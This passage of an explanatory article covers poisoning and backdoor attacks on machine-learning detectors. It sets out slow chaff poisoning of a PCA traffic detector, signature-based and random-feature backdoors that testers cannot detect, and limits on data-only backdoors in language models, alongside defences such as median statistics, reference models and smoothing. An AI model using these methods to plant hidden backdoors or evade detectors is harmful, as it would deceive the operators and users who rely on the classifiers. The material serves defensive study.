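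At the three slower rates, the PCA detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. At the 15% rate, it rejected much more at first, but within about a month it had learned from so much chaff that its rejection rate fell to the same level.

Traffic that grows 5% a week is up almost 16% by the third week. A one-week attack needed an increase of about 18% to make the detector miss half of the floods, so going slowly doesn't greatly reduce the final increase in traffic. Its main advantage is that no single week looks unusual.

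### A detector built on medians

PCA is easy to mislead because it measures variation by the standard deviation, which gives extreme values a lot of weight. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation instead:

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

For the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the MAD is 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 39.6 and the MAD stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

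Without an attack, ANTIDOTE worked nearly as well as the PCA detector. In one-week attacks with realistic chaff, it missed about half as many floods as the PCA detector. In the longer attacks, the two faster growth rates eventually worked against the attacker, because ANTIDOTE flagged more and more of the chaff as abnormal and kept it out of the next week's training data. At the slower rates, the number of missed floods kept rising gradually, though it seemed to level off in the end.

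The results for longer attacks come from simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data, but it drifted so much that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without an attack. The simulation's stable traffic was ideal for the PCA detector, so its failure there is strong evidence of a weakness. ANTIDOTE's success is less conclusive, because the simulation didn't test whether ANTIDOTE can distinguish slow poisoning from ordinary drift.

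Other kinds of detector may be less vulnerable. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that neural networks for detecting attacks on industrial control systems were fairly robust to poisoning during retraining.

### Fixed and rolling reference models

An operator can look for slow poisoning by comparing each new model with an older one, as Securelist recommended for mail filters. How well this works depends on the age of the older model.

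Suppose an operator investigates whenever a new model's learned average traffic for any link is more than 10% above the reference model's. An attacker increases the traffic on one route by 2% a week. If the reference is always last week's model, the difference stays at 2% and the operator never investigates. If the reference is a fixed model from before the attack, the difference reaches 10.4% in the fifth week (1.02⁵ = 1.104). In the experiment, attacks at this rate took up to ten weeks to get more than half of the floods past the PCA detector, so investigating in the fifth week could be early enough.

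A fixed reference becomes less useful as honest traffic changes. If traffic grows by 1% a week without any attack, it differs from the reference by more than 10% by the tenth week. Concept drift can be much worse. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) cites an experiment by Zizzo and colleagues with two data sets collected at different times from the same test facility. The drift between them was enough to make a detector trained on the older data useless.

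The operator can keep an old model just for comparison, since a reference model doesn't have to classify live traffic. But once ordinary drift alone exceeds the 10% limit, the comparison raises a false alarm every week. Replacing the reference with a recent model stops these alarms. If an attack is already under way, though, the new reference has been trained on some of the poisoned data, and the operator will measure later changes against it.

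Keeping several references of different ages and checking which links have changed would help. Ordinary growth usually affects much of a network, while chaff on one route affects only the links along it, an average of 4.5 links in Abilene. A routing change can also affect just a few links, so this pattern would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove an attack.

Another option is to train on all past data instead of only last week's. Huang and colleagues discuss this for a simpler detector, which flags any measurement further than a distance R from the average of the past ones. If the detector has n past measurements, one poisoned measurement at the very edge moves the average by about R/n. The next one moves it slightly less, because n has grown. Even if no honest data arrives in the meantime, moving the average by a distance d takes about

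n(e^(d/R) − 1)

poisoned measurements. With 1,000 past measurements, the attacker needs about 1,700 to move the average by R, but about 147,000 to move it by 5R. The drawback is that honest changes also have less and less effect, so the detector adapts to drift more and more slowly.

An operator can test for missed network floods more directly, because anyone can simulate a flood. The researchers measured missed attacks by simulating one flood on each of Abilene's 144 routes in each of the week's 2,016 five-minute periods, 290,304 floods in all. An operator could run the same test on every new model, much like a golden set, and the attacker could not gradually change what the test counts as a flood.

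The operator would need to check the miss rate on each route separately, because a rise from 3.67% to 50% on one route would raise the overall rate only to about 4.0%.

### A trigger made from a digital signature

Simulating floods works because the operator can produce the harmful inputs, but only the attacker can produce an input that activates the backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

This attacker trains the model. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to build a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier, then secretly sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval. An antivirus firm would run a similar risk if it bought a finished malware classifier from a dishonest supplier. Spammers and malware authors who can only send in messages or files don't have this power.

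The method relies on digital signatures, which people normally use to prove who wrote a message. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public one. With the secret key, the signer can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message is practically impossible, even for someone who has seen many signed messages. The attack has four steps:

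1. The attacker trains an honest classifier and generates a pair of keys.
2. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, with the public key built in.
3. For each input, the checker treats one part as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is invalid, the classifier gives its honest verdict. If it is valid, the classifier gives the verdict the attacker wants.
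4. To get a malicious file through, the attacker signs it with the secret key and writes the signature into a part of the file that doesn't affect what the program does.

The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs with a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, so any efficient way to find a difference would also be an efficient way to break the signature scheme. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, which rules out trying every possible signature. If a forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a common security target in cryptography, a tester who tries a trillion inputs a second would need about ten billion billion years.

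The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. If they exist, the method can add a backdoor to any classifier.

The clean-label attacks on malware classifiers hardly changed clean accuracy. Here, clean accuracy doesn't change at all on any test set the buyer could realistically collect, and neither does the false positive rate or any other measurement based on the classifier's verdicts.

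Capturing a signed file doesn't help the defender make another one, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Blocking that file doesn't stop the attacker from signing as many others as necessary.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. The rebuilt network is similar in size, with only one more layer. A buyer might notice that training has no effect and become suspicious.

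### Hiding the backdoor from someone who can read the model

The signature method hides the backdoor only from testers who submit inputs and look at the verdicts. A buyer who examines the model itself might find the signature checker, because the method does not disguise it.

A second result by Goldwasser and colleagues covers buyers who can see every weight in the model and all the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, the main example being a simple network that uses random Fourier features. This network has one hidden layer and computes

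verdict(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The standard method draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never trains them. It trains only the weights wᵢ.

The attacker follows this method on the buyer's own data, except that they tamper with the random numbers. The numbers look like ordinary random draws, but the attacker knows a secret vector k for which every gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the sum, and therefore the verdict. The attacker can do this to any input, and adding k changes only a small part of it.

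Telling these numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving continuous learning with errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are also the basis of much post-quantum cryptography. A similar backdoor for another network with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the task of finding a hidden direction of extra variation that involves only a few features.

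The second kind of backdoor is easier to copy than the first. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract one from the other to get k, then use k on any other input.

The proof doesn't cover most neural networks in practical use, because they have many layers and developers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They left open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers could survive ordinary training.

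### Limits on an attacker who only supplies data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) suggests that attackers who can only poison the training data cannot get the same protection from cryptography. In the paper's setup, a secret rule determines which inputs contain the trigger. The attacker supplies training examples labelled according to this rule, and the trained model then follows it.

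The model has therefore learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training program and get a model that also recognises the trigger. If no efficient program can learn the rule, the attacker's training will fail too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules with a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance with the other rule, which was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

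The proof doesn't give operators a way to discover a backdoor, because it assumes the defender already has examples of inputs with the trigger. An antivirus firm that has never knowingly caught such a file has no examples to learn the rule from. The proof also covers only rules that reach the model through the labels. It doesn't directly apply to the clean-label attacks on malware classifiers, where every label was correct and the attacker conveyed the information through the choice of files.

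Attackers with more control over the model can do even better. Kaneko notes that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues wrote a backdoor directly into a model's weights. In 2025, Christiano and colleagues described backdoors that no efficient defence can counter if the attacker chooses the model's whole function.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't find a backdoor may still be able to prevent or disable it. If the buyer specifies the training method, the supplier can prove mathematically that it followed that method. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a supplier can plant the second kind of backdoor by tampering with them alone. Alternatively, the buyer could supply these numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and the approach doesn't suit a buyer who is paying the supplier to choose the method.

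Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that works when the model is in use. Instead of classifying an input once, the operator adds random noise to several copies and averages the results:

smoothed score(x) = average of h(x + noise)

If the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, the alteration barely changes the average. In the simplest signature backdoor, for example, the noise would spoil the signature. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use an error-correcting code, which lets the checker recover a damaged signature. More noise might defeat the code, but it also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

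Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or looking inside the model. Their methods build on random self-reducibility, a property of some problems that makes it possible to work out the answer for a particular input from the answers for random inputs.

Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, and a backdoored model is right for almost every number but returns 0 for 7. To find the answer for 7 without entering 7, the operator picks a random number, such as 5,210, and runs the model on 5,210 and 5,217. The outputs are 15,630 and 15,651, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The attacker can't prepare for this because the operator picks a new random number each time.

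If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, a pair of queries gives a wrong result at most about 2% of the time. The operator can query several pairs and take the most common result, which will almost always be right. This method only needs the model to be right on most random inputs, which ordinary accuracy tests can show even though they can't find the backdoor.

The defence depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. In the example, the operator must know that the correct outputs follow a straight line, but doesn't need to know its slope. Malware detection has no obvious rule of this kind, because adding random numbers to a program's features usually gives a list that matches no real program and so has no correct label.
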